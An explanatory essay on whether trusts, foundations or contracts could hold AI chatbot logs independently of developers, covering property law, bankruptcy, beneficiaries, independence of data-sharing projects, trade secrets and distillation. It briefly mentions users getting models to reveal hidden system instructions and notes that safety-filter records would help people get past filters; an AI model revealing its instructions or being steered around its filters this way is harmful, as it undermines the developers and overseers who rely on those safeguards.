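Copyright binds even people who never signed a contract. If the trustees owned the copyright in the logs, a company that bought the logs would still need a licence from them to make copies. But users may own the copyright in what they typed, and a record that a server writes automatically may not be original enough to have any. The UK and the EU also give the maker of a database a separate right that protects the investment in it, but the United States has no equivalent, and American companies generally can't claim the European rights. A developer would also be reluctant to ask trustees for permission to copy records that it needs to fix its own product.

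Rights of confidence would mostly restrict the trustees, because the developer would be confiding in them and would have the right to stop them disclosing the information. Lau and colleagues explain that a duty of confidence generally binds only the people in the relationship, though an English court can also restrain an outsider who knows that the information is confidential.

Users' rights would be slow to use and incomplete. Under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, people can ask a company for all the personal data it has about them, but the company has a month to reply and can choose the format. The right to move data to another service requires a machine-readable format but covers only data the person provided, knowingly or not. In 2019 Delacroix and Lawrence thought legislators would have to change the law before people could hand these rights to a trustee, since the GDPR expressly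 let organisations act for them only in complaints and court cases. McFarlane called it "a big 'if'" whether people could assign the rights at all.

Contractual rights are therefore the most useful thing a developer could give. A contract could require it to send new logs every week, keep the originals for five years, and let auditors check the trustees' copy against them, which could reveal conversations the developer had left out. Seattle's university also got its bike data under contracts.

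### The law in Britain, the islands and the United States

The UK Parliament appeared to reopen the property question when it passed the *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, which took effect in England, Wales and Northern Ireland on December 2, 2025. English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property: things in possession, such as a bicycle, and things in action, such as a debt, which the owner can enforce only by going to court. Cryptocurrencies fit neither description well. Under the Act, a thing can be property even if it belongs to neither category, and the courts decide what qualifies.

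Logs probably do not qualify as property. The Law Commission, the official body that recommended the Act, said in 2024 that "pure information" would never qualify and that digital files and records were unlikely to in most cases, according to Pinsent Masons' *Law Commission clarifies new digital asset property law intentions*. The main difficulty is that property has to be "rivalrous", meaning one person's use gets in the way of another's. A bitcoin meets this test because two people can't both spend it, but logs seem to fail it because a developer and a trustee can read the same conversation at once.

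The Law Commission first proposed saying that digital things were "capable of being" property. It changed this to "not prevented from being" after people worried that the first wording would let anything at all count as property (Freshfields' *Law Commission publishes draft bill on digital assets as personal property*). After the Act came into force, Christopher Pollard, a lawyer at Edwin Coe, said that "you cannot own data under English law, you can only control it" (Edwin Coe's *Key Takeaways Digital Assets Roundtable* (2026)).

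English law also generally requires a purpose trust to be charitable. A log trust could qualify, because useful research counts as education, which is a charitable purpose. Lau and colleagues cite the test from *McGovern v Attorney-General* (1982): the subject must be worth studying, the trust must intend to share what it learns, and the public or a large enough section of it must benefit. In that case, a trust set up by Amnesty International did not qualify as charitable because some of its purposes were political. A trust that studied AI logs and published its findings would probably qualify, but one set up to campaign for stricter AI laws probably would not.

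A trust that isn't charitable could use the law of a place that allows such trusts. McFarlane suggests the Cayman Islands, and says an English court could recognise the trust under an international convention. Jersey is another option, and LifeCycle was a trust of this kind. But LifeCycle doesn't prove that data alone can support a trust in Jersey, because the trustee also held several hundred bicycle lights, which would have been enough even if the data did not count as property.

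The Isle of Man offers a different vehicle, the data asset foundation. At Edwin Coe's roundtable, James Kingston, a director of DAO SPV, said that the new structures in Jersey and the Isle of Man "tightly bind ownership to use" and called the result almost a trust of rights to use data. He was discussing businesses that want to make money from their data. Either island can decide what its own courts treat as an asset, but that decision would not necessarily bind a court in California, where a dispute over an AI developer's logs might well end up.

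The most encouraging authority for a log trust is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which the US Supreme Court considered whether a pesticide maker's trade secrets were property for which the government might owe compensation. In explaining why they could be, the Court remarked that a trade secret can be assigned, can be the property of a trust, and passes to the trustee in a bankruptcy. The remark is helpful but not decisive, because the case did not involve a data trust.

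The remark also covers only logs that are trade secrets. Marinotti, in *Data Types, Data Doubts, Data Trusts*, argues that American trust law does not allow a general data trust, because "data" includes things as different as trade secrets, personal details and digital files, which need different rules. This is compatible with *Monsanto*, since American trustees could still hold the secret parts of a developer's logs. But publishing a secret destroys it, so the trustees would lose this part of the trust's property whenever they released it to the public, and would do better to hold contractual rights as well.

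### Companies, foundations and contracts

The ODI's lawyers considered four alternatives to a traditional trust: a contract, an ordinary company, a community interest company and a public body. Many projects have used contracts and ordinary companies. In the Food Standards Agency's *Food Data Trust Legal, Structuring and Governance Report* (2021), lawyers advising on a trust for food-safety data left out the legal trust because they thought it would get in the way of the project's aims.

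Using contracts alone avoids setting up a new organisation, but the parties have to repeat the rules in every agreement, and each party has to enforce its own agreements. The lawyers expected that organisations would then share data only on very specific terms. People can assert property rights against the whole world, but contractual rights only against someone who has taken on the duty (Law Commission, 2024). For AI logs, an outsider harmed by a chatbot would usually have no contract to enforce.

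The food-safety lawyers thought that if the project needed a separate organisation, a company limited by guarantee would probably suit it best. Such a company has members instead of shareholders, who promise to pay a small sum if it fails. It can sign contracts, employ people and take legal responsibility for mistakes. An English trust can't do these things in its own name, so its trustees have to do them. But a company's directors owe their duties mainly to the company, and people who want the logs used properly may have no right to sue them. Delacroix and Lawrence argue that neither a contract nor a company can easily reproduce a court's power to supervise trustees and intervene when they go wrong.

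A foundation is a legal person that has no owners and must follow its written purposes. Stalla-Bourdillon, Carmichael and Wintour, in *Fostering trustworthy data sharing*, recommend the Channel Islands version, in which a council runs the foundation and an independent guardian oversees it. The guardian can have the power to veto the council's decisions, which is more than the enforcer of a trust can do. For AI logs, a guardian could stop a council that had become too close to a developer from suppressing a study that would embarrass the developer. English law has no equivalent role. Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues suggest writing one into a company's rules, but say specialists still need to work out whether this would be enough.

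A data trust can also combine these forms. LifeCycle's trustee was a company, so it could sign contracts and still owe the duties of a trustee. Berry reports in *Data Stewardship* that Jersey's experts looked at purpose trusts as well as foundations in 2021 workshops, before the island chose a trust for its pilot.

A trust can bind outsiders, which usually gives it a great advantage over these alternatives. If a trustee wrongly gives away a house, the beneficiaries can often get it back from whoever has it. The advantage is smaller for logs because, even if the beneficiaries recovered a stolen drive, they could not take back what the thief had read or copied from it.

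### If the developer is sold or goes bankrupt

Suppose a developer gives trustees a copy of a year's logs, on drives that the trustees own. The contract lets the trustees study the copy and publish their findings, and requires the developer to send new logs every week. A year later, the developer is in financial trouble.

If another company buys the developer's shares, the developer is still the same legal person, and its contract still binds it. The trustees can still use the old logs and demand new ones, although they may have to go to court if the new owner is less willing to cooperate.

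The buyer might instead purchase only the developer's models, servers and original logs, and not the company itself. The trustees would keep their copy of the logs, and the buyer could use the originals. But a contract doesn't normally bind a buyer who never agreed to it, so the weekly deliveries would stop. The trustees could sue the developer, which may have no assets left. The developer could have promised at the outset to sell only to a buyer who would take on the contract, but if it broke that promise, the trustees might find out too late to stop the sale.

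Bankruptcy further weakens the promise of new logs. In England, a company's liquidator can disclaim an unprofitable contract, and in the United States a bankrupt company can reject one. The trustees could then claim damages but, like the other creditors, would probably recover only a fraction of what they were owed. They could probably keep using the year of logs they already had. The US Supreme Court decided in 2019, in a case about a trademark licence, that rejecting a contract does not take back rights the company has already granted. Creditors might challenge the original deposit as a gift of valuable property, but because the developer had kept its own logs, they would have to show that sharing a copy had made the company poorer.

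More seriously, whoever buys the logs from the bankrupt developer may also buy its trade secrets and the right to enforce the trustees' duty of confidence. If the contract let the trustees publish only with the developer's approval, the buyer could withhold it. The trustees would be safer with a permanent right to publish under rules the developer had accepted from the start.

So the trustees would probably keep the archive but could easily lose the supply of new logs. That loss would be serious, because developers replace their models often and the archive would soon cover systems that few people still used. A trust would do no better than a company or a foundation, since each would depend on a contract with the developer for new logs. A law requiring whoever ran the models to supply logs would be more reliable, because it would also apply to the buyer.

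The legal form matters more if the organisation that holds the logs goes bankrupt. A trustee's own creditors have no claim on what it holds on trust, so a new trustee could take over the drives and the contracts. An ordinary company or foundation that owned the drives outright would have to use them to pay its debts, and its liquidator might try to sell the logs. The lawyers who advised on food-safety data recommended deciding in advance what would happen to the data if the organisation failed, and setting aside money to look after it.

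## Whom the trustees would serve and how they would stay independent

The third premise is that the trustees of AI logs can identify whom they serve. A solicitor who looks after money for a grandson's education knows this because the trust names the grandson. AI logs concern several groups with opposing interests, and the trustees' decisions would depend heavily on which group they served.

Suppose the trustees find 120 conversations in which a chatbot told people with syphilis that they could not infect anyone once their sore had healed. The advice was wrong, because the sore heals by itself while the infection remains. Several of the users' partners, who had never used the chatbot, caught the disease. Some users had described affairs in enough detail for a spouse to recognise the story even without names. Publishing the conversations would let doctors see how the model went wrong, but it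 would also humiliate people who had asked for help in private.

### Four possible beneficiaries

Delacroix and Lawrence want trustees to serve the people the data is about, who here are mainly the users. Trustees with undivided loyalty to users would keep the 120 conversations private unless the people in them agreed to publication. They would also press the developer to correct the model and contact everyone it had misled. But they would owe the same loyalty to millions of other users, who might ask the chatbot the same question and would benefit from a public warning. The obvious compromise is to announce the defect and withhold the text, but outside doctors would then have to rely on the trustees' account of what the chatbot said.

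The trustees could instead serve the developer. Trust law allows a settlor to be a beneficiary, and Lau and colleagues point out that even a trustee can be one, as long as there are other beneficiaries. Trustees loyal to the developer would tell it about the defect privately and let it fix the model. They would publish only if that helped the developer, for instance because a newspaper was about to break the story. Users would get a better chatbot but might never learn that its earlier advice had been dangerous.

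Loyalty to developers would be even harder if several of them placed their logs in the same trust. If the trustees found that company A's model gave wrong advice five times as often as company B's, publishing the comparison would help B and hurt A. Trustees who had to be loyal to both companies could hardly publish it, although such comparisons would be among the most useful things a shared trust could produce.

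The infected partners belong to a third group, people who have never used an AI system but are harmed by one. They need evidence more than publicity. Trustees loyal only to this group would try to find them, tell them what the chatbot had said, and give them the relevant conversation to use in court. That would reveal a user's affair to the partner the user had hidden it from, and help that partner sue the company that supplied the logs.

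It would also be hard to know who belonged to this group. English law lets trustees hold property for a class of people without a complete list, provided they can say whether any given person is in the class. But a court might need years to decide whether a chatbot's answer had caused an infection, and until then the trustees would not know whether the infected person was a beneficiary.

Trustees who served the public at large would announce the defect at once and release as much of the text as others needed to check it. The 120 users are members of the public too, but if the trustees simply weighed these users' embarrassment against everyone else's health, they would always decide against the users.

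"The public" can also mean different things to different sponsors. In *The future of data trusts and the global race to dominate AI*, Artyushina (2021) points out that governments expect public data trusts to protect people's privacy and help national AI industries. A government that wanted its own AI companies to succeed might decide that the public interest required the trustees to keep quiet about the defect.

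A trust could name all four groups as beneficiaries, and the trustees would then have to treat them fairly. But that duty does not settle whether to publish the conversations, so whoever wrote the trust's terms would have to rank the groups or set rules for such cases.

### Why a trust for the public needs a purpose

The ODI's lawyers objected that data is not property, and they also argued that trustees must act for the beneficiaries and not for the wider public. If a trust served only one company's users, for example, its trustees could not approve a study that would help hospitals but not those users.

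Naming the public as the beneficiary does not solve this. A private trust needs beneficiaries whom the trustees and the courts can identify, because otherwise nobody could hold the trustees to their duties. In 1986 an English court rejected a trust that West Yorkshire's county council had tried to create for the county's inhabitants, because a class of about 2.5 million people was too large for the trust to work. A trust that let its trustees choose which of a popular chatbot's users to benefit might fail for the same reason.

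English law makes an exception for charitable trusts, which can serve a purpose without having beneficiaries in the legal sense. The ODI's lawyers did not examine charitable trusts because they thought the restrictions of charity law would suit only a minority of data trusts. A research trust for AI logs would probably be in that minority.

Lau and colleagues compare a charitable data trust to a library that is allowed to admit only certain researchers. Charity law requires the trust to share research results, but not to open the data to everyone. In the syphilis case, the trustees could let a few approved doctors read the 120 conversations and publish their conclusions. The public would get the warning and some outside confirmation of it, without anyone's spouse reading the conversations. The infected partners would benefit less, because the trustees would have no duty to find them or help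 them in court.

The developer and its competitors could still benefit from a charitable trust by using the findings to improve their products. Lau and colleagues cite an English case in which the court held that a body that published law reports was charitable, even though lawyers used the reports to earn a living.

The main drawback is that the people a charity helps usually cannot enforce its duties. In England, the Attorney General, who is the government's chief legal adviser, or the Charity Commission enforces them. If the trustees suppressed the doctors' conclusions to please the developer, a user could complain to the Commission but could not sue the trustees as a beneficiary. These public officials are independent of the developer, but they have many other charities to watch.

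UK Biobank, a charitable company with trustees, looks after health data from half a million volunteers for a public purpose, which is to improve the prevention, diagnosis and treatment of serious illness. Approved researchers from universities and industry, in Britain and abroad, can use the data in a form that does not identify the volunteers. The volunteers gain from better medicine in the same way as everyone else. The trustees therefore have to decide only whether a study of dementia, for example, would serve that purpose within the limits the volunteers accepted, not whether it would be good for each volunteer.

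UK Biobank has operated on this basis since 2006, so trustees can evidently serve a research purpose at large scale for many years. But its volunteers gave their data for research, whereas the people in the syphilis conversations wanted medical advice. They also have little reason to fear the results, while a developer that supplied logs would have a great deal to fear from a study of its model's mistakes. Zhao's *Data Charitable Trusts* proposes charitable trusts for health data and argues that they could also work under Chinese trust law.

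A purpose that isn't charitable, such as campaigning for stricter AI laws, needs a different kind of trust. English law rejects most such trusts because they have no beneficiary or public official to enforce them. Jersey allows them if somebody acts as enforcer, as JTC Trustees did for the island's cycling trust. According to the ODI's *A data trust provides independent, fiduciary stewardship of data*, Facebook used a non-charitable trust to create an external board that rules on content removal.

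An enforcer could concentrate on a single trust, which no attorney general can do. But a developer that chose and paid the enforcer would control the person whose job was to take the trustees to court. It would be safer to let a consumer organisation or a data-protection regulator choose the enforcer.

A charitable research purpose seems the best choice for most AI logs. The trust's terms could protect users with fixed limits, such as a ban on publishing conversations without consent, instead of making users the beneficiaries. The third premise then holds in modified form, since the trustees would need to identify a purpose and its limits rather than a group of people.

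### What users would lose

A data trust lets trustees decide what happens to a person's data. Van der Sloot and Keymolen (2022), in *Can we trust trust-based data governance models?*, count this as an advantage because people no longer have to consent to every use. But they point out that a trust cannot negotiate separate terms for each person, so it has to sort people into groups and make compromises. Some of the 120 users might want the trustees to publish their conversations to spare other people the same mistake, while others would be horrified. A single rule for all of them would override somebody's wishes.

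Van der Sloot and Keymolen also worry that data trusts would increase the use of personal data. People who would never give their data to a company might give it to a trust, which could then pass it on to the company. The pooled data would attract hackers, and companies would have a reason to seek influence over the trust's board. People could also lose their legal rights over the data if the trust released only totals and averages, because data-protection law covers information about identifiable people. Van der Sloot and Keymolen think the answer to whether society should want data trusts at all "may well be no".

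In practice, individuals may have little control to lose. Delacroix and Lawrence argued in 2019 that few people have the time or knowledge to find out what companies do with their data, let alone to stop them. They cite a study in which some large organisations reported that no one had ever asked to see their own data, more than fifteen years after people gained the legal right to do so. Van der Sloot and Keymolen accept much of this, and estimate that about 5,000 organisations process the average person's data.

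Delacroix and Lawrence's proposal would give people some control by letting them move between trusts with different policies. A trust's terms could also require the trustees to consult members before important decisions.

Choice would work much less well for a trust whose settlor is the developer. The users would not have chosen the trust, and they could not move their conversations to another. The developer could let them opt out, but people with embarrassing conversations would be most likely to opt out, and the trustees might never see the syphilis advice. Participants at a 2019 workshop on data trusts in Cambridge raised a related concern that people who understood the system would protect themselves and leave out those who most needed help.

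These objections are weaker when a trust is compared with the present arrangement, in which the developer holds the conversations and decides alone what to do with them. Trustees would add to the risk because more people would have access, but they would have no product to defend. Van der Sloot and Keymolen suggest that lawmakers consider giving the people whose data is held a representative on the committee that decides who gets access. For AI logs, a representative with a vote would give users back some of the control that a purpose trust takes away.

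### Testing whether trustees are independent

None of this would help if the developer controlled the trustees. Almost any organisation can call itself independent, so it is better to ask four questions whose answers outsiders can check:

1. Who appoints and removes the trustees?
2. Who pays for their work?
3. Who can inspect the incoming records to see whether any are missing?
4. Who can sue if the developer or the trustees break their promises?

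Two projects with Facebook data are useful tests, although neither was a trust. In 2018, the political scientist Gary King and the law professor Nathaniel Persily founded Social Science One to give researchers access to company data. King and Persily (2019) explain in *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships* that consultants who saw a company's data usually needed its permission to publish, while outside academics were free to publish but couldn't see the data.

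Social Science One divided these roles between two groups. A commission of senior academics made the decisions. Some members signed confidentiality agreements, which let them see what Facebook had but barred them from publishing from it without Facebook's approval. The commission chose outside researchers, who would receive selected data and publish without asking Facebook. The commission's role was therefore close to that of a log trust's trustees.

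The second project studied the effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 US election. King and Persily recommended Natalie Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker to lead the outside academics, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram Impact Democratic Processes*. Stroud and Tucker recruited colleagues from Social Science One. They worked with researchers at Meta, Facebook's parent company, on experiments that changed what consenting users saw. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, observed the project for three years and discussed it with Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

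| | Social Science One | Meta election studies |
|---|---|---|
| Who appointed the people in charge | Facebook and the charitable foundations chose the first two chairs, who appointed the rest of the commission | King and Persily recommended the two academic leaders to Meta, and the leaders recruited the team |
| Who paid | Eight foundations, through a shared fund | Meta paid for the research, but the outside academics took no money from it |
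| Who could look for missing records | Commission members who had signed confidentiality agreements | Meta's staff; the academics could check code and watch analyses on a shared screen |
| What outsiders could do if the company broke its promises | The commission had a duty to tell the public | Wagner could comment publicly |

Neither arrangement relied on the courts. Social Science One had more independent funding and, on paper, better access to the data. But Facebook helped choose the chairs, selected the general topics, and could block a project that threatened privacy, its legal position or its "competitive standing". A developer that could block projects on competitive grounds could block almost any study of its model's failures.

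### How Social Science One lost half the users

The promised data arrived very late. In August 2019, Alondra Nelson, president of the Social Science Research Council, which managed the grants, said that the 83 chosen researchers had only part of the data they expected. Some could not complete their projects. The foundations recommended winding the project down if Facebook did not deliver by September 30 (Nelson, 2019, *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson*).

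Facebook missed the deadline. In December, Social Science One's European advisers and its two chairs called the situation "untenable" and said the foundations had begun to withdraw. By then, researchers had received a reduced dataset that the advisers considered "extremely limited in scientific value". In a later joint statement, Social Science One and Facebook described the foundations' involvement as a planned one-year term and said they would continue the project together.

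The foundations' money had kept Facebook from controlling the grants, but it gave the foundations little power over Facebook. They could threaten to stop paying, but that would hurt the researchers far more than the company. The chairs used their right to criticise Facebook publicly, and Facebook released the main dataset two months later. The criticism may have prompted the release, or Facebook's engineers may have finally solved the privacy problems that it blamed for the delay. PYMNTS's *Unprecedented Facebook Data-Sharing Plan Takes Off After Privacy Delays* (2020) reports that scientists had not expected to wait two years.

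The new dataset covered links people had shared on Facebook and how often users had viewed or clicked on them. In September 2021, Facebook admitted that it had accidentally left out Americans with no detectable political leaning, who made up about half of its US users. King said dozens of papers had relied on the faulty data, according to Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*.

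Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the error when he noticed that the dataset did not match a report Facebook had published on its most widely viewed content (Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021)). He was one of the advisers who had signed the December 2019 statement, in which they warned that every finding depended on trusting Facebook to supply complete data and called for independent auditors.

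The error had a modest effect on at least one study. In a 2022 addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues repeated their analysis with the corrected data. They had found that fake news made up 10% of clicks in the dataset, compared with 2.5% in a more representative sample of Facebook use. The dataset exaggerated the problem because it included only links shared publicly at least 100 times, and fake news was more likely to pass that threshold. With the missing users restored, the figure fell to 7%, so the dataset overstated fake news by about three times instead of four. The error had made Facebook look worse, so it was probably an honest mistake.

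An honest mistake of this size went unnoticed for about 19 months, even though members of the commission had a right to see Facebook's data. The right to inspect records is of little use unless somebody has the time and skill to exercise it. Trustees of AI logs could check for missing data by talking to the chatbot through ordinary-looking accounts and seeing whether those conversations appeared in the logs. If the developer had left out half its users at random, the chance that conversations from 20 such accounts would all appear is about one in a million. The trustees would need about 300 test conversations to have a 95% chance of noticing that 1% of conversations were missing at random.

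The test would work less well against a developer that deliberately removed its most damaging conversations, unless the test conversations resembled them. Casas, Dagher and O'Loughlin (2025) argue in *How do we get platforms to share data with independent researchers?* that companies have strong incentives to comply only partially, even after everyone has agreed on the rules. Trustees would therefore also need access to the developer's own systems, or auditors with that access.

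### Independence by permission

In the election studies, Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and it could not censor findings, according to the Moody College of Communication's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms in 2020 Election*. The outside academics had the final say over the text. Meta described them as having "full operational and intellectual independence" in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media and Democracy* (2023).

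Wagner thought the research was rigorous and trustworthy, but he called it "independence by permission" and said it should not be a model for other projects. Most of his criticisms concern the period before the academics had findings to publish. They never had the raw data on individual users, and former Meta employees told him that the company's researchers would answer questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information.

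In one case, the academics asked for data on who followed whom, and Meta refused. After a journal accepted their paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that the academics could have used network data after all. Wagner told Hendrix that he could not tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other. Trustees who depended on a developer's staff to explain its logs could easily end up in the same position.

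Meta also influenced which papers came out first. Its researchers recommended starting with the experiments, which they expected to show the smallest effects. This was reasonable, since experiments are quicker to analyse and journals like them. But the first headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for political division. Nick Clegg, a senior Meta executive, said the results added to evidence that the company's platforms alone did not cause harmful polarisation. Wagner and the journal *Science* both thought he had overstated the findings.

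One of those experiments compared Facebook's usual news feed with a chronological feed. Meta made 63 emergency changes to the usual feed during the experiment, and the published paper did not report them. This made it harder to know what the chronological feed was being compared with. AI developers also change their models and safety filters frequently, so trustees would need a record of those changes to interpret the logs.

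Independence of this kind is also expensive. *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?* puts Meta's reported spending on the project at $20 million to $25 million. Few charities could pay that much for each developer, so a log trust would probably need money from the developers or the government. King and Persily suggest that a company could pay into an independent trust, which would distribute the money to researchers. If a developer had to pay several years' costs in advance, with no right to a refund, it could not cut the trustees' budget to punish them for an embarrassing report.

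The developer should not be able to appoint or remove trustees. A panel of universities, consumer groups and professional bodies could appoint them for fixed terms, and only a court or regulator should be able to dismiss them early. Meta's right to refuse data on legal or privacy grounds was reasonable in principle, but Meta decided when those grounds applied. In a log trust, an outside arbitrator could decide instead, and the trustees could sue if the developer ignored the decision. If the trustees were too timid to sue, the regulator or enforcer could take the trustees to court.

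## Trade secrets in AI logs

The argument's fourth premise is that trustees can separate trade secrets and personal details from what the public needs. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. A developer could claim that almost everything in its logs is a trade secret. Transport companies have made similarly broad claims in disputes over trip counts, emergency plans and the number of cars that stopped in a power cut.

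### Uber, Lyft and the zip codes

In 2014 Seattle limited Uber, Lyft and similar companies to 150 drivers each. The companies backed a petition to overturn the limit, and the city dropped the limit in exchange for quarterly reports. The reports listed the number of rides, the zip codes where rides started and ended, and the share of ride requests that went unfilled.

In January 2016 Jeff Kirk, a ride-share analyst in Texas, used Washington State's public records law to ask Seattle for ride-share companies' reports from the second half of 2015. Researchers use such data to look for redlining, the practice of giving worse service to neighbourhoods where many people of colour live. The companies went to court, and a judge barred the city from releasing the zip code figures because they were trade secrets. In *Lyft, Inc. v. City of Seattle* (2018), five of the Washington Supreme Court's nine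 justices overturned that order.

The majority accepted that the reports were trade secrets, though it called the question close. Every driver knew the zip codes of their own trips, but none had the whole set, and the companies restricted access to it even among their own staff. The same reasoning could cover AI logs, because each user has a copy of their own conversations but only the developer has all of them.

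Even for trade secrets, the records law required the companies to prove that releasing the reports to the public "would clearly not be in the public interest" and would substantially and irreparably damage someone or a vital function of government. The trial judge had reasoned that publishing a secret destroys it, which is irreparable. The majority found this circular, since every trade secret would pass that test.

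The trial judge had also thought that the public could rely on the city to check the reports for redlining. The majority disagreed, because the records law exists so that people can check on their government. It also disagreed that heat maps would be enough for researchers. A private trust would not normally have to follow this law, but its trustees would face the same objection if they announced that they had studied the logs and found nothing wrong.

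The court sent the case back for the trial judge to apply the stricter test to each company separately, without ordering the city to release anything. Lyft was much smaller than Uber and had argued that Uber could use its figures to drive it out of Seattle. That risk might justify keeping Lyft's figures secret, but it did not justify protecting Uber's. Trustees of AI logs would need to make the same distinction, because disclosing a figure could ruin a small developer when disclosing a similar one might hardly affect a large developer.

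The companies stopped fighting disclosure in September 2018, before the trial judge had applied the new test. According to Government Technology's *Uber Lyft Ridership Numbers in Seattle Come to Light*, they were on pace for more than 31 million trips that year, about six times as many as Seattle's taxis had provided at their peak. A Lyft manager had warned the court that disclosure could force the company to leave the city, but Lyft was still operating there when the figures appeared in the press.

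A city employee told Young that Lyft had privately said it was less concerned about rivals than about regulators, who might see that it failed to serve some groups of people. This is one person's account of a private conversation, but it is plausible because cities can use such data to justify new rules, as New York later did when it used trip data to support a 2018 law on drivers' pay. The lawsuit made Lyft more cautious elsewhere. In 2017 it withdrew from a plan to provide subsidised rides to public transport in Seattle and Los Angeles, partly because the transport agencies wanted detailed trip data.

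### Waymo's redactions

Waymo, Google's sister company, runs driverless taxis. In October 2021, someone asked California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for Waymo's application to put its cars on public roads. The DMV let Waymo black out whatever the company considered a trade secret, and Waymo blacked out major portions, including some of the DMV's own questions. Government Technology's *Waymo Sues DMV to Keep Robotaxi Safety Data Secret* lists what Waymo wanted to hide, such as its emergency plans and crash descriptions.

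The requester objected, and the DMV told Waymo that it would release everything unless a court stopped it. Waymo sued. In *Waymo LLC v. California Department of Motor Vehicles* (2022), a Sacramento County Superior Court judge granted a preliminary injunction, which blocks release while the case continues, and said Waymo was very likely to win.

But the judge heard only Waymo's side, because the DMV did not oppose the injunction and the requester never appeared. California law would have let the judge override the secrecy if it concealed fraud or caused injustice, but nobody presented evidence of either. So the ruling is weak evidence on whether a description of a crash is a trade secret. Waymo won largely because nobody had both the money and the duty to argue against it. The trustees of a data trust could have that duty.

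Four years later, Waymo made the bolder claim that even the number of its cars that stopped during a blackout was confidential. On December 20, 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. According to the transcript of the California Public Utilities Commission's *Prehearing Conference* (2026), Judge Robert Mason asked whether the number was confidential. Waymo's lawyer said it was, because anyone could combine it with a map of the dark traffic lights and learn how heavily Waymo was using its fleet. Mason pointed out that the commission had not yet ruled on such claims.

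Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) gave the commission the number in a public filing. Its cars had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. In over 96% of cases the car drove on by itself, so someone had to retrieve the car in at most 63. Waymo added in a footnote that it was disclosing the figure voluntarily and reserved its right to claim confidentiality in future.

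The filing also revealed that 829 Waymo cars had operated in the area during those hours. That figure reveals more about how Waymo uses its fleet than the number of stops does, so the stop count cannot have been a very valuable secret. The lawyer's reasoning still had some basis, because figures that look harmless can reveal a lot when combined.

### What a total can give away

If only two developers sell AI systems to a country's hospitals, and a trust publishes their combined figures for March, each developer can subtract its own figures from the totals to work out the other's.

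| | Requests | Refusals | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published total | 900,000 | 27,000 | 3% |
| A's own figures | 600,000 | 6,000 | 1% |
| What A learns about B | 300,000 | 21,000 | 7% |

A now knows the size of B's business, and A's sales staff can tell hospitals that B's system refuses seven times as often. B can learn A's figures by doing the same subtraction.

Differential privacy would not prevent this. Noise that hides a single request might change the total by two or three, which makes no difference to an estimate of 300,000. To hide B's whole business, the trustees would need to add noise on the scale of hundreds of thousands of requests, which would make the total useless.

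A third developer helps only if it is large enough. If C handled 15,000 requests, the total would be 915,000. B could subtract its own 300,000 and estimate A's business at 615,000, only 2.5% too high. Statistical offices withhold a total if the second-largest contributor could use it to estimate the largest one's figure to within a chosen margin, such as 10%. Few companies build frontier AI, so trustees who followed this rule would have to withhold many of the more detailed totals.

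The trustees could instead publish refusal rates without volumes. Hospitals have good reason to want the rates, which describe how a product behaves, while the volumes mostly interest competitors. But the trustees would have to leave out the combined rate. If they published 1% for A, 7% for B and 3% overall, anyone could work out that A handled two-thirds of the requests, since only that split gives an average of 3%. A could then calculate B's volume from its own.

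Some developers would also call their refusal rates a trade secret. The trustees should ask how a rival could use these rates, other than by accurately reporting them to customers.

### What rivals could learn from AI logs

Usage volumes and customer lists are the parts of AI logs most like the Seattle reports. If a log showed that one law firm sent a developer 40,000 contracts a month, a rival developer would know to approach that firm and roughly what discount to offer.

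Logs also contain hidden instructions, the text that a developer or its customer places before a conversation to tell the model how to behave. The developer's own instructions are often a weak secret. Anthropic has published those for its Claude apps since 2024, and users regularly get other companies' models to repeat theirs. A customer's instructions can be worth more. A tax adviser might spend months writing 30 pages of instructions, and anyone who copied them could offer much the same service the next day. The adviser owns that secret but may not know that the trust exists.

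Records of safety filters show which requests a developer blocks and sometimes how close a request came to the threshold for blocking. These records could save a competitor some work, but they would be more useful to people who want to get past the filters.

Finally, the model's outputs may be a trade secret when millions of them are collected together, because a rival can use them to build a competing model, even though a single answer is hardly a secret once the developer has given it to a user.

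### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. Suppose a company wants its model to fix software bugs as well as the best model on the market does.

1. It collects 200,000 bugs and asks the stronger model to fix each one.
2. It runs the repaired programs and throws away the fixes that fail, which leaves 150,000.
3. It trains its own model to reproduce these fixes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word.
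4. It tests the model on new bugs, finds what it still gets wrong, and asks the stronger model for more examples of that kind.

In the third step, the company's model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then calculates a penalty, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the token the stronger model wrote. If that probability is 20%, the penalty is 1.61. At 80%, it is 0.22. The program makes small changes to the model's internal numbers to reduce the total penalty, and repeats this over all the examples. The model gradually learns methods that also work on bugs that were not in the examples.

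Developers routinely train smaller, cheaper models on the outputs of their own stronger models. A rival with those outputs can do the same without seeing the stronger model's weights or training data.

AI transcripts are samples of the product itself, which no mobility trust ever held. A company with a record of every bike trip in Seattle would know where to put its bikes, but it would still have to buy them. A trust that released transcripts in bulk would give companies material they could use to help build a competing AI system.

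The number of examples a rival needs depends on their quality. In 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues raised an open model's score on a mathematics competition from about 27% to 50% by training it on only 1,000 hard questions, with reasoning and answers from a Google model. They had chosen the questions carefully from a much larger set, and 1,000 random chats about recipes and cover letters would help far less.

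### Whether rivals need the logs

One objection is that releasing outputs is unlikely to do much damage, because rivals can already get all the outputs they want by using the product. At a price of $20 per million tokens, for instance, a million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $20,000, which is trivial for an AI company.

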